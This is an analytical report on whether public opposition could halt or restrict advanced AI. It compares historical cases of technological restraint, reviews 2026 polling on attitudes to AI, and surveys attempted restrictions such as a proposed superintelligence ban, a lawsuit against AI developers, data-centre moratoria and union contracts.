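A technology that many countries gave up would be a better precedent for stopping one altogether. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for such precedents in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have expected a large gain from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Katja Grace, a researcher at the group, lists many candidates, including fracking, human cloning and some medical trials. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) guesses that the economic forces behind new technology are "feebler than commonly thought". Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn this into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. If neglect could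 delay penicillin for eleven years, deliberate opposition might delay other valuable technologies for longer.

**Nuclear power** is the case with the best evidence on cost. Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares how several countries turned against it. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 triggered Italy's turn. In a referendum the next year, 70 to 80 per cent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three technical questions, and by 1990 the country had shut all four of its plants. A later government wanted to build new ones, but in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan. Germany also responded to Fukushima by passing a phase-out law, and it closed its last reactors in 2023.

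The United States never banned nuclear power. Local protests stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s and grew into national organisations, which failed to defeat the industry in national politics. But the federal regulator kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The country has completed only two reactors that it started after 1978, both in Georgia. Heninger is unsure whether activists planned this or whether the regulator had no incentive to get plants built.

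These decisions were expensive. Heninger cites an estimate that shutting half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth about $0.2 billion. A pro-nuclear Italian government estimated that Italy lost more than €50 billion in total. For the United States, Heninger calculates that cheaper reactors could save $16 billion a year, and perhaps 20,000 lives, if they replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity. The financial saving would be marginal if they replaced natural gas, which has since taken over much of coal's share.

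A ban in one country did not stop others from using nuclear power. When Heninger wrote, nuclear power was illegal in Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Georgia and Uruguay, and Spain, Belgium, Switzerland and Taiwan planned to phase it out. But France generated 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, and China and India were each building ten or more reactors. Referendums could also go for or against nuclear power. *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, by Forstner, Meyer and colleagues, includes a history of the referendum that preserved it in Sweden.

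Restraint on nuclear power has also weakened as demand for electricity has changed. Coda Story, a news site, reports that Giorgia Meloni's government is trying to bring reactors back to Italy, almost forty years after the first vote. In the United States, technology firms are among the main backers of a nuclear revival because they want power for data centres, including those that run AI. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that local opposition could still obstruct the revival if nearby communities bear the risks and get few of the benefits.

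**Human reproductive cloning** has been restrained more widely and steadily. The restrictions were prompted by Scottish scientists' announcement in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The following year the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that promotes human rights, opened a treaty against human cloning. Roughly 70 countries have since banned it in national law, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005. The United States has no federal ban, but no American clinic offers cloning. After nearly thirty years, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human.

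Grace notes that countries barely pursue cloning or the genetic alteration of humans, although she thinks these would make them more competitive, and that they held back without an explicit agreement. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But cloning people offers little profit. Any gain in talent would take about twenty years to appear, the clinic would capture little of it, and infertile couples have other treatments. The restraint on these technologies shows that disgust can be strong and international, but it is weaker evidence about AI because nobody stood to make large profits from cloning.

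**Genetically modified crops** were profitable, but only some regions restricted them. They reached European shops in the late 1990s, shortly after the mad-cow crisis had damaged trust in food regulators. The European Union stopped approving new varieties from 1998 to 2004. Since 2015 its members have been allowed to ban cultivation in their own territory, and more than half did so within months. Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina planted the crops on a vast scale. Europe's farmers gave up the savings on labour and insecticide that made the crops popular elsewhere, but kept importing modified soybeans to feed their animals. The bans have therefore restricted European farming much more than European consumption. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the crops only as a plausible example, which AI Impacts has not yet studied.

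### What made restraint work

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from the group's three completed case studies, which cover nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the climate) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He puts most weight on social norms, especially when they support regulation that officials can enforce. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers with Covid would have risked its survival as well as a fine. A few scientists can also have a large influence early in a technology's development. Geoengineering research was nearly taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

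Regulators also have a reason to delay. They take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well, so refusal is safer for them. Blocking a technology's use can then slow its development. Engineers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, but when power companies stopped ordering reactors, this learning stopped and nuclear power remained too expensive to compete. For AI, this would strengthen the argument that limits on use also weaken the incentive to build better systems.

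Korzekwa has a serious doubt about all three cases because the benefits were large for society but hard for any one company to capture. Faster vaccine trials might have saved many thousands of lives without earning Pfizer much more. Cleaner air from nuclear power greatly benefits the public but earns nothing for the firm that builds the reactor. AI companies, by contrast, expect to charge for what their systems do. The cases therefore show that societies will forgo public benefits, sometimes very large ones, but are weaker evidence about whether they will forgo private profits.

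*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, gives a wider range of examples, including weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. By his count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear-weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In England, investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need further analysis.

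Maas argues that we underestimate how common restraint is because people remember the dangerous weapons that states built and forget the ones they planned but never built. He is probably right about what people remember, but that doesn't show that restraint is common for technologies as attractive as AI. Many of his examples were expensive or of doubtful use. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but the cars' batteries also gave them a poor range. We can't tell from a long list of abandoned projects how often societies give up working, profitable technologies unless we also know how often they went ahead with them.

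Some of Maas's cases are better examples of delay. He suggests that early work on neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, may have lost decades because the available hardware and funding favoured a rival method. In the early 1990s, DARPA, the American military's research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop thinking machines. Neither setback was permanent. Machine intelligence remained an attractive goal, and when better hardware made the abandoned approach practical, researchers returned to it.

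Maas doesn't expect restraint to be easy for AI. States and companies found it easier to drop a technology when it needed many years of work with no profitable product along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these features are absent or weaker for AI. AI companies, for instance, already earn money from products while they develop more advanced systems. Public aversion to AI may have grown since he wrote in 2022, but that income has grown too.

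### How AI compares

The table below rates AGI on five features that helped restraint last or undermined it in the cases above. The ratings are rough judgements. "Visibility" means how easily outsiders can see that someone is making or using the technology.

| Feature | Human cloning | Nuclear power | Modified crops | Docks and petrol pumps | AGI | Does it favour restraint of AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
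| **Economic value** | Low | High, but much of it public | Moderate | Low to moderate | Very high, and companies can charge for it | No |
| **Military value** | Very low | Some, through links to weapons | Very low | Low | Very high | No |
| **Visibility** | Moderate | Very high | Moderate; laboratories can test crops | Very high | High for large data centres, low for what they compute | Partly |
| **Number of producers** | Few clinics with the skill | Few | Few seed companies, many farmers | Few ports, many petrol stations | Few leading developers, many followers | Partly |
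| **Substitutes** | Fertility treatment | Coal, gas, wind, solar | Ordinary seed | Human workers | Human workers | Yes, for now |

The biggest obstacle to stopping AGI is its economic and military value, which Frey thinks is also what turned governments against the workers. The history of nuclear weapons offers some hope to advocates of restraint, since most states that considered building them did not end up with them. But the strongest military powers kept theirs, and several of the other states could rely on a powerful ally's protection. If AI follows the same pattern, most countries might go without their own AGI while the United States and China continued to develop it.

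It is harder to judge how visible AI development would be to regulators. Inspectors can recognise a reactor long before anyone switches it on, but Korzekwa points out that they may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine. Large training runs need many specialised chips, and few companies can afford them, which would help a regulator at the start. Whether governments could keep monitoring AI development for decades depends on how much computing power a dangerous system will need in future.

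Germany had to replace the electricity from the reactors it closed, but a country that refused AGI would have nothing to replace, because its economy already runs on human labour. It could keep its present standard of living and give up only the additional growth, which makes restraint more tolerable than AGI's enormous potential value suggests. Restraint would be less tolerable if low birth rates left too few people to do the work.

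The clearest difference between AI and past cases is that the disadvantage of restricting AI would grow over time. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol costs drivers about as little each year as the last, because pumping petrol hasn't become much more valuable. AI keeps improving in places that don't restrict it, so a country that abstains would fall further behind each year, and its voters would see what they were missing. Nuclear engineering could stagnate when the leading countries stopped building, but AI developers could still learn from customers abroad if one country limited AI use.

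AGI would also affect most trades at once, while the threshing machine and the container each threatened one. It could therefore have far more opponents, but protecting all their jobs would be far more expensive. New Jersey can protect 7,000 gas station attendants for a few cents a gallon because everyone else pays a little. If a law protected most of the workforce, the people paying the higher prices would largely be the people whose jobs it saved, and they might reasonably disagree about whether it was worth it.

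Abandoned AI would be unusually easy to restart. A country that stops building reactors loses its specialist firms and experienced welders, and may need decades to recover them. A trained AI model is a file, so a company could store it on a disk during a government ban on its use and run it again soon after the ban ended, provided it still had the chips.

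## What do people want done about AI?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. There is much less evidence that they want a complete stop, and at the start of 2026 AI ranked low among the issues they cared about. The polls therefore only partly support the claim that public opposition would stop or limit advanced AI, since people who dislike AI may still disagree about which law, if any, should limit it.

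### Slower, safer or stopped

AP-NORC, a joint research centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026 (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four per cent said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8 per cent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too quickly, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. In February, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026, *Americans and AI 2026*) found a similar share, 63 per cent, among 5,119 adults. Pew Research Center (2026) gives their question as "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing...", and people could answer that they were not sure. In a YouGov (2026) poll for the Economist around the end of May, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said "too quickly".

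People who think AI is moving too fast could want anything from a ban to a little more time to retrain. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked more directly about policy in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. When asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, 68 per cent said too little, as did 58 per cent of Republicans, and only 8 per cent said too much. But 67 per cent of Gottfried and colleagues' respondents had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. Many people must therefore want more regulation from a government that they doubt can do it well, which could make it harder to unite them behind a bill.

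Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that about a third of respondents would let AI assist with hiring decisions if it did not make the final call, and about a quarter would let it assist with parole decisions. Three-quarters want employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants. These are limits on deployment, and some are mild. For example, a firm could meet the disclosure rule by adding a sentence to its job advertisements.

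According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans in September wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The best evidence of support for a halt comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In its survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent felt that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. In a longer analysis of the same survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those shares total well over 100 per cent, so more than a third of respondents must have supported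 both. The two policies are compatible if the pause comes first, but many respondents probably wanted caution in general and had not chosen between a pause and regulation. They might also disagree later about what counts as proof. If no evidence would satisfy them, the pause they support would be a permanent stop.

It is harder to tell how many people would accept compensation instead. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to protect American workers. But a government could protect workers by forbidding automation or by paying for retraining.

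Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. Jacobs asked those with jobs whether they would quit for a guaranteed income, starting at 60 per cent of their salary and rising in steps to 120 per cent. About three-quarters said they would leave for their current salary or less, and a fifth would refuse even 120 per cent. Money might therefore reconcile most workers to losing their jobs, but the typical offer was far more generous than unemployment benefit. The choice was also hypothetical, and people may feel differently about leaving a job than about an employer replacing them.

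### How the question changes the answer

Americans can seem hopeful or gloomy about AI, depending on what pollsters ask. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos that asked people about AI's effect on society and on themselves. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited or more concerned. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports views on AI in science and technology, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters whether AI would be more helpful or more harmful. The table below compares these results with others from Annenberg and from Gottfried and colleagues.

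| Subject of the question | Pollster | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on medical research over ten years | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 57% | 16% |
| AI in science and technology will make life better or worse for the average person | University of Wisconsin–Madison | 45% | 35% |
| AI will be more helpful or more harmful | Foundation for American Innovation | 42% | 39% |
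| AI is good or bad for you personally | ABC News | 50% | 49% |
| AI is good or bad for society | ABC News | 42% | 57% |
| Effect on society over 20 years | Gottfried and colleagues | 16% | 40% |
| More excited or more concerned | Pew Research Center | 9% | 52% |
| Effect on employment and jobs over ten years | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 12% | 58% |

Poll results vary partly because the polls offer different answers. Almost everyone in the ABC poll chose good or bad, but 31 per cent of Gottfried and colleagues' respondents expected AI's effects on society to be equally positive and negative. People with mixed feelings therefore count as supporters or critics in the ABC poll, but as neither in the other.

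The subject of the question seems to matter more. Annenberg used the same wording to ask about medical research and jobs and got nearly opposite results. A campaign against AI in general would have to reassure people that they won't lose the medical advances they hope for, while a campaign about jobs would start with most people on its side. The audience for a jobs campaign is also growing. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs.

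Most voters favoured caution in developing AI even when a poll question mentioned a possible drawback. In a December 2025 poll by Fox News, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach, and only 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Many people do value American leadership, but they don't seem to want to give up safety for it. In June 2026, 43 per cent told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important.

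However, voters could easily choose caution in the Fox question because it mentioned a downside for the country but none for them personally. Someone who wants careful development might feel differently if it meant a smaller pension or the loss of a tool they use every day.

### Why people use what they distrust

Many of these critics also use AI. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026, although Gottfried and colleagues changed the question between the two surveys, which may explain part of the rise. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows a similar trend between April and November 2025, when the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 per cent and the share who used it daily at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent.

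The growth may not have continued through 2026. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in early spring and in summer, and the share who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22 to 16 per cent. School holidays can't fully explain the drop, because use also fell among people over 65. But this is a single comparison over only four months.

Opinion of AI has worsened since 2020. In polls by Research!America, a group that promotes medical research, the share who thought AI had tremendous potential to improve life fell from about 52 per cent in 2020 to 43 per cent in 2026. The share who thought it posed significant risks rose from about 33 to 49 per cent. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that people were using AI more while their opinion of it worsened. In Pew's polls, however, the share who were more concerned than excited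 jumped from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52 per cent the following summer, and has barely moved since.

People can consistently use AI and want less of it. An office worker who gives up a chatbot may fall behind colleagues who keep theirs, and one lost customer will not slow the industry. A law that applied to everyone would avoid both problems. This may be why half of the people in the ABC poll called AI good for themselves while a majority called it bad for society.

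The benefits are also easier to notice than the harms. Thirty per cent of adults told Gottfried and colleagues that chatbots helped their productivity, and 5 per cent said that chatbots hurt it. Most people expect job losses to happen to others. In the spring, only 29 per cent of adults told Annenberg that they were worried about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI. Among those who were working, the figure was about 4 in 10.

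Annenberg's figures give only limited support to the idea that using AI wins people over, so that opposition would fade as AI spread. Frequent users are much less gloomy about AI's effect on the country, with 29 per cent expecting it to be negative, compared with 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month. But 63 per cent of frequent users still think the government has done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71 per cent of non-users. The idea also fits young adults poorly. Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet 65 per cent of those under 30 told ABC's pollsters that AI was bad for society, more than in any older group.

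Widespread use of AI makes the stigma that Miller predicted less likely, but it is less of an obstacle for opponents who want laws to restrict the companies that build AI. Users can support stricter rules for developers without expecting to lose their chatbots, and they may not realise that strict enough rules would keep them from getting better ones.

### What workers would hand over

Workers are more welcoming of AI when asked about particular tasks. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) built a database called WORKBank from the answers of 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations. They asked workers only about tasks in their own occupation that can be done on a computer, which they took from the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. A credit analyst, for example, might be asked about judging the risk of a loan from financial statements.

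The workers first considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether automating it would threaten their job. They then imagined that AI could do the task completely and answered the question "how much do you want it to do it for you?" from 1, "not at all", to 5, "entirely". The average rating was above 3, "moderately", for 46.1 per cent of the 844 tasks, and Shao and colleagues counted this as a positive attitude to automating them.

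This figure is a share of tasks, so it doesn't mean that 46 per cent of workers want AI to do their jobs. Few tasks attracted strong feelings either way, with about 7 per cent averaging 4 or more and about 6 per cent averaging 2 or less. The averages are rough, because only about eight people rated each task. Shao and colleagues recruited partly through websites for online work, whose users may be unusually comfortable with technology. They collected the answers between January and May 2025, when AI agents were much less capable, so some workers who welcomed the agents' help then may see them as competition now.

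The workers' reasons suggest that most expected to keep their jobs. In 69 per cent of the ratings of 3 or more, they said that automation would free their time for more valuable work, which helps them only if their employer still wants them to do that work. In recorded interviews, 28 per cent expressed fear or other negative feelings about using AI at work, most commonly because they didn't trust its accuracy. Just under a quarter of this group, or about 6 per cent of all participants, feared that AI would replace them.

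A worker could welcome the automation of every tedious task and still oppose AGI, which could also do the interesting ones. But workers who hand over one task at a time may not notice when the remaining tasks no longer justify a full-time job.

### Attitudes in other countries

A worldwide ban would need support well beyond the United States, and attitudes to AI differ between countries. In the survey by Jacobs, British workers were among the most pessimistic. Only 14 per cent of Britons expected AI's economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens, although two-thirds had used a chatbot. Danish workers feared for their own jobs the least, and Danes who expected AI to help the national economy outnumbered those who expected harm by 24 percentage points. Danish employers can dismiss people easily, but the state gives generous support to those who lose their jobs. This may partly explain why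 Danes are calmer, though four countries are too few to test the idea. If so, compensation policy could reduce opposition before any jobs disappear.

Workers in Britain and the United States thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, as in the ABC poll. Jacobs found the opposite in Denmark and especially in India, where workers were more worried about their own careers and 27 per cent called automation by AI the greatest threat to them over the next decade. But Jacobs recruited the Indian sample online, and 77 per cent of it had a degree, so it represents India's office workers better than its whole population. Many of those office workers are in software and outsourcing, where foreign clients could replace them with AI.

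Jacobs did not survey China, Japan or South Korea, so the study can't show whether people in East Asia would support restraint. Opinion in China matters especially because, if China refused to join a ban, a leading AI developer would be free to continue.

### Do people vote on it?

A large majority can have little influence if its members care more about other things. In January 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 Americans and ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance. But AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, and the ranking predates much of the conflict over data centres.

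Opposition to data centres grew quickly in the months that followed. According to Annenberg, the share of adults who would oppose new ones in their area rose from 49 per cent in early spring to 61 per cent in summer, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 per cent. By October, about two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country. Opinions that change this fast could also change back, and people's answers to Annenberg in the spring only moderately predicted their answers in the summer.

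The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first national test of the issue. In CBS News' exit polls, reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters said data centres were a major factor. Large majorities opposed having a data centre in their community, both nationally and in every close Senate race. But other issues mattered more, and CBS News (2026) concluded from the exit polls that economic issues had dragged down the president's party.

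CBS argues that opposition to data centres helped Democratic candidates, because exit polls show that most opponents voted for them. This is weak evidence, since Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to oppose data centres, and many of these voters would probably have chosen a Democrat anyway. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. More would have switched if the issue had been decisive for them.

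Voters who care about AI also lack an obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. This leaves room for a politician to campaign against AI, but in 2026 opponents of AI could not count on either party to do so.

Jacobs grouped workers by what they valued most in a job: pay, purpose, company or status. In none of the four groups was there a statistically significant link between how likely workers thought AI was to replace them within ten years and whether they intended to vote for a right-wing or populist party. Earlier research had linked automation to rising support for populist parties. The results may differ because AI worries different people. Earlier automation mostly threatened routine manual work, but 40 per cent of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely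 to take their job, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers.

Jacobs did find some link between feeling threatened by AI and support for redistribution in Britain, the only country where the survey covered redistribution. Among workers who mainly valued the company of others, those who felt more threatened by AI were further left on economic policy. The difference was small, and workers who mainly valued pay, who were already the furthest left, showed no clear sign of it.

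About half of the workers who valued purpose, company or status and expected AI to take their own job still thought it would increase the work available in their industry. Jacobs found that workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political system was rigged, and that those among them who valued purpose or pay were more favourable to redistribution.

These results are correlations, and they may arise because pessimistic people expect the worst from both AI and politics. But if the British pattern holds more generally, workers who feel threatened by AI may be more willing to demand a share of its profits than to join a new movement against it.

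## Which restrictions on AI have been adopted or attempted?

By early December 2026, American officials had delayed dozens of data centres and taken driverless cars off California's freeways, but no American law prohibited companies from building more capable AI models. The restrictions in force mostly affected where companies could put their computers, or how they could use AI in particular jobs and places. Measures aimed at AI development were still bills and lawsuits.

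### Attempts to stop development

The most ambitious of these is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond human level, but their summary of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that could do most paid work would almost certainly meet this definition, so the bill would permanently ban AGI too. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity.

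The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders to ban superintelligence would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to send the department their plans before building a system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said that the pause would not cover all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

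The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, which include the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If the sponsors are right, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but the objection is serious because many voters who want slower AI also use it.

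*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that in September the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. The Democrats won back Congress in November, which helps, but not enough to make the bill likely to pass. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. If it passed, President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

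According to Reason, Casar told an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. Such a law could slow AI development a good deal if companies rely on AI to do their research, but they would still be free to pursue AGI with human researchers.

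Some campaigners have gone to court instead. On 12 November, four non-profit groups filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to the Associated Press's *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, one of the four, the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban and called for "a more measured approach".

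The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies' own leaders. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists developing AGI among the five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful. As of 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

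The plaintiffs are asking a state judge for something that Congress has never come close to passing. Private groups that sue under this law must also show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when most of the harm they fear has not happened yet. An order would bind only the defendants, but they include the leading American developers, so even a temporary one would slow AI development more than any refusal of a data centre has.

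### Refusing the data centres

Opponents can also try to limit AI by restricting where companies build data centres. In March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, that would halt construction nationwide until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Senate referred it to a committee.

New York has gone furthest among the states. On 4 June its legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium on certain permits for large data centres, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill, but issued a narrower executive order on 14 July. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, a law firm's note, predicts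 that she will veto the bill by the end of the year.

Hochul's order requires the state's environmental department to stop processing certain permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until another state agency finishes a study of the centres' effects on electricity, water, air and nearby residents. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline.

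New York's pause on state permits for data centres has considerable exemptions. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order doesn't affect permits from local governments or applications that the Department of Environmental Conservation had already declared complete. It also exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including the state's own AI consortium. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) therefore warns against treating the order as a blanket ban.

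It is hard to tell how much construction the order has stopped. DLA Piper reports that requests to connect data centres to New York's grid totalled nearly 12 gigawatts in May 2026, of which more than 8 had joined the queue in 2025, but a request does not commit a developer to build. The headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives one estimate of the value of the halted projects. But Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) mentions a $19.4 billion project in Genesee County that a member of Hochul's staff expected the order to affect if the project still needed state permits. The $10 billion estimate either leaves that project out or is much too low.

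The order also suggests that Hochul wants better terms from the industry more than she wants to keep it out. It directs state agencies to help towns negotiate for local jobs and investment, and to consider making data centres pay towards the grid. By 12 February 2027, officials must publish a proposal for connecting large electricity users. If the industry accepts the terms, New York will have delayed some data centres and raised their costs without blocking them.

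Local opponents elsewhere have blocked more projects than New York has. Data Center Watch, which tracks political risks to American data centres, counted 75 projects worth $130 billion that opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, about as much as in all of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*). The number of opposition groups had doubled to 833, in 49 states. In the second quarter, the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion (TechSpot, 2026, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*).

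*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion. That is slightly less than the second-quarter figure, yet the headline says cancellations doubled, so the two figures probably measure different things. They don't show whether opponents became more or less successful during the year.

The three figures total $262 billion, less than 3 per cent of the $10 trillion build-out that Davis and Olson describe. The comparison is rough, because the $10 trillion isn't a nine-month total and a project delayed in two quarters may be counted twice. Many delayed projects will eventually go ahead, although new sites may be getting harder to find. Data Center Watch (2026) reports in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that state and local governments from Alaska to Florida are acting before anyone has proposed a project. Developers used to be able to move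 to a county without organised opposition, but there may soon be fewer such counties.

### Limits on use

California has shown that a regulator can quickly restrict an AI product already in use. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The ban also affected AI use outside California, because Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide, according to a November Fortune report on the company's safety record. But the cars continued to run on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

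California imposed the restriction because of how the cars behaved on the road, not to protect taxi drivers, so the reason for it disappears if Waymo fixes the problem. Supporters of a rule meant to save drivers' jobs would care more about keeping it as the cars improved.

Other rules reserve particular decisions for people. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use it for administrative work, and people in Illinois can still confide in a general chatbot. A California law that took effect in 2025 requires a doctor or another qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary, though the insurer can still use AI to prepare the case. Both laws keep a human responsible but don't set how many people must be employed. If AI did most of the preparation,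 one doctor might review many more cases in a day.

Hollywood's unions won limits that were more directly about jobs. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that barred studios from treating AI as a writer or making writers use it. Studios had to tell writers when material they gave them was produced by AI, and could not use that material to reduce a writer's credit. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a requirement that studios get an actor's consent for a digital copy of them and pay for it. Studios that wanted to use a wholly artificial performer in place of a person had to notify the union and bargain over it.

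These contracts are the closest match to the claim that public opposition would stop or limit advanced AI, since workers saw a threat to their jobs and acted before AI could replace them. But the contracts bound only the studios that signed them, not anyone else making films or videos with AI. They also lasted only about three years, so the unions have to defend the limits in each new negotiation, after the technology has improved. The writers could use AI too, which suggests that they wanted control over it and a share of what it earned. Dockworkers have made similar agreements about machinery for decades.

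### What politicians propose

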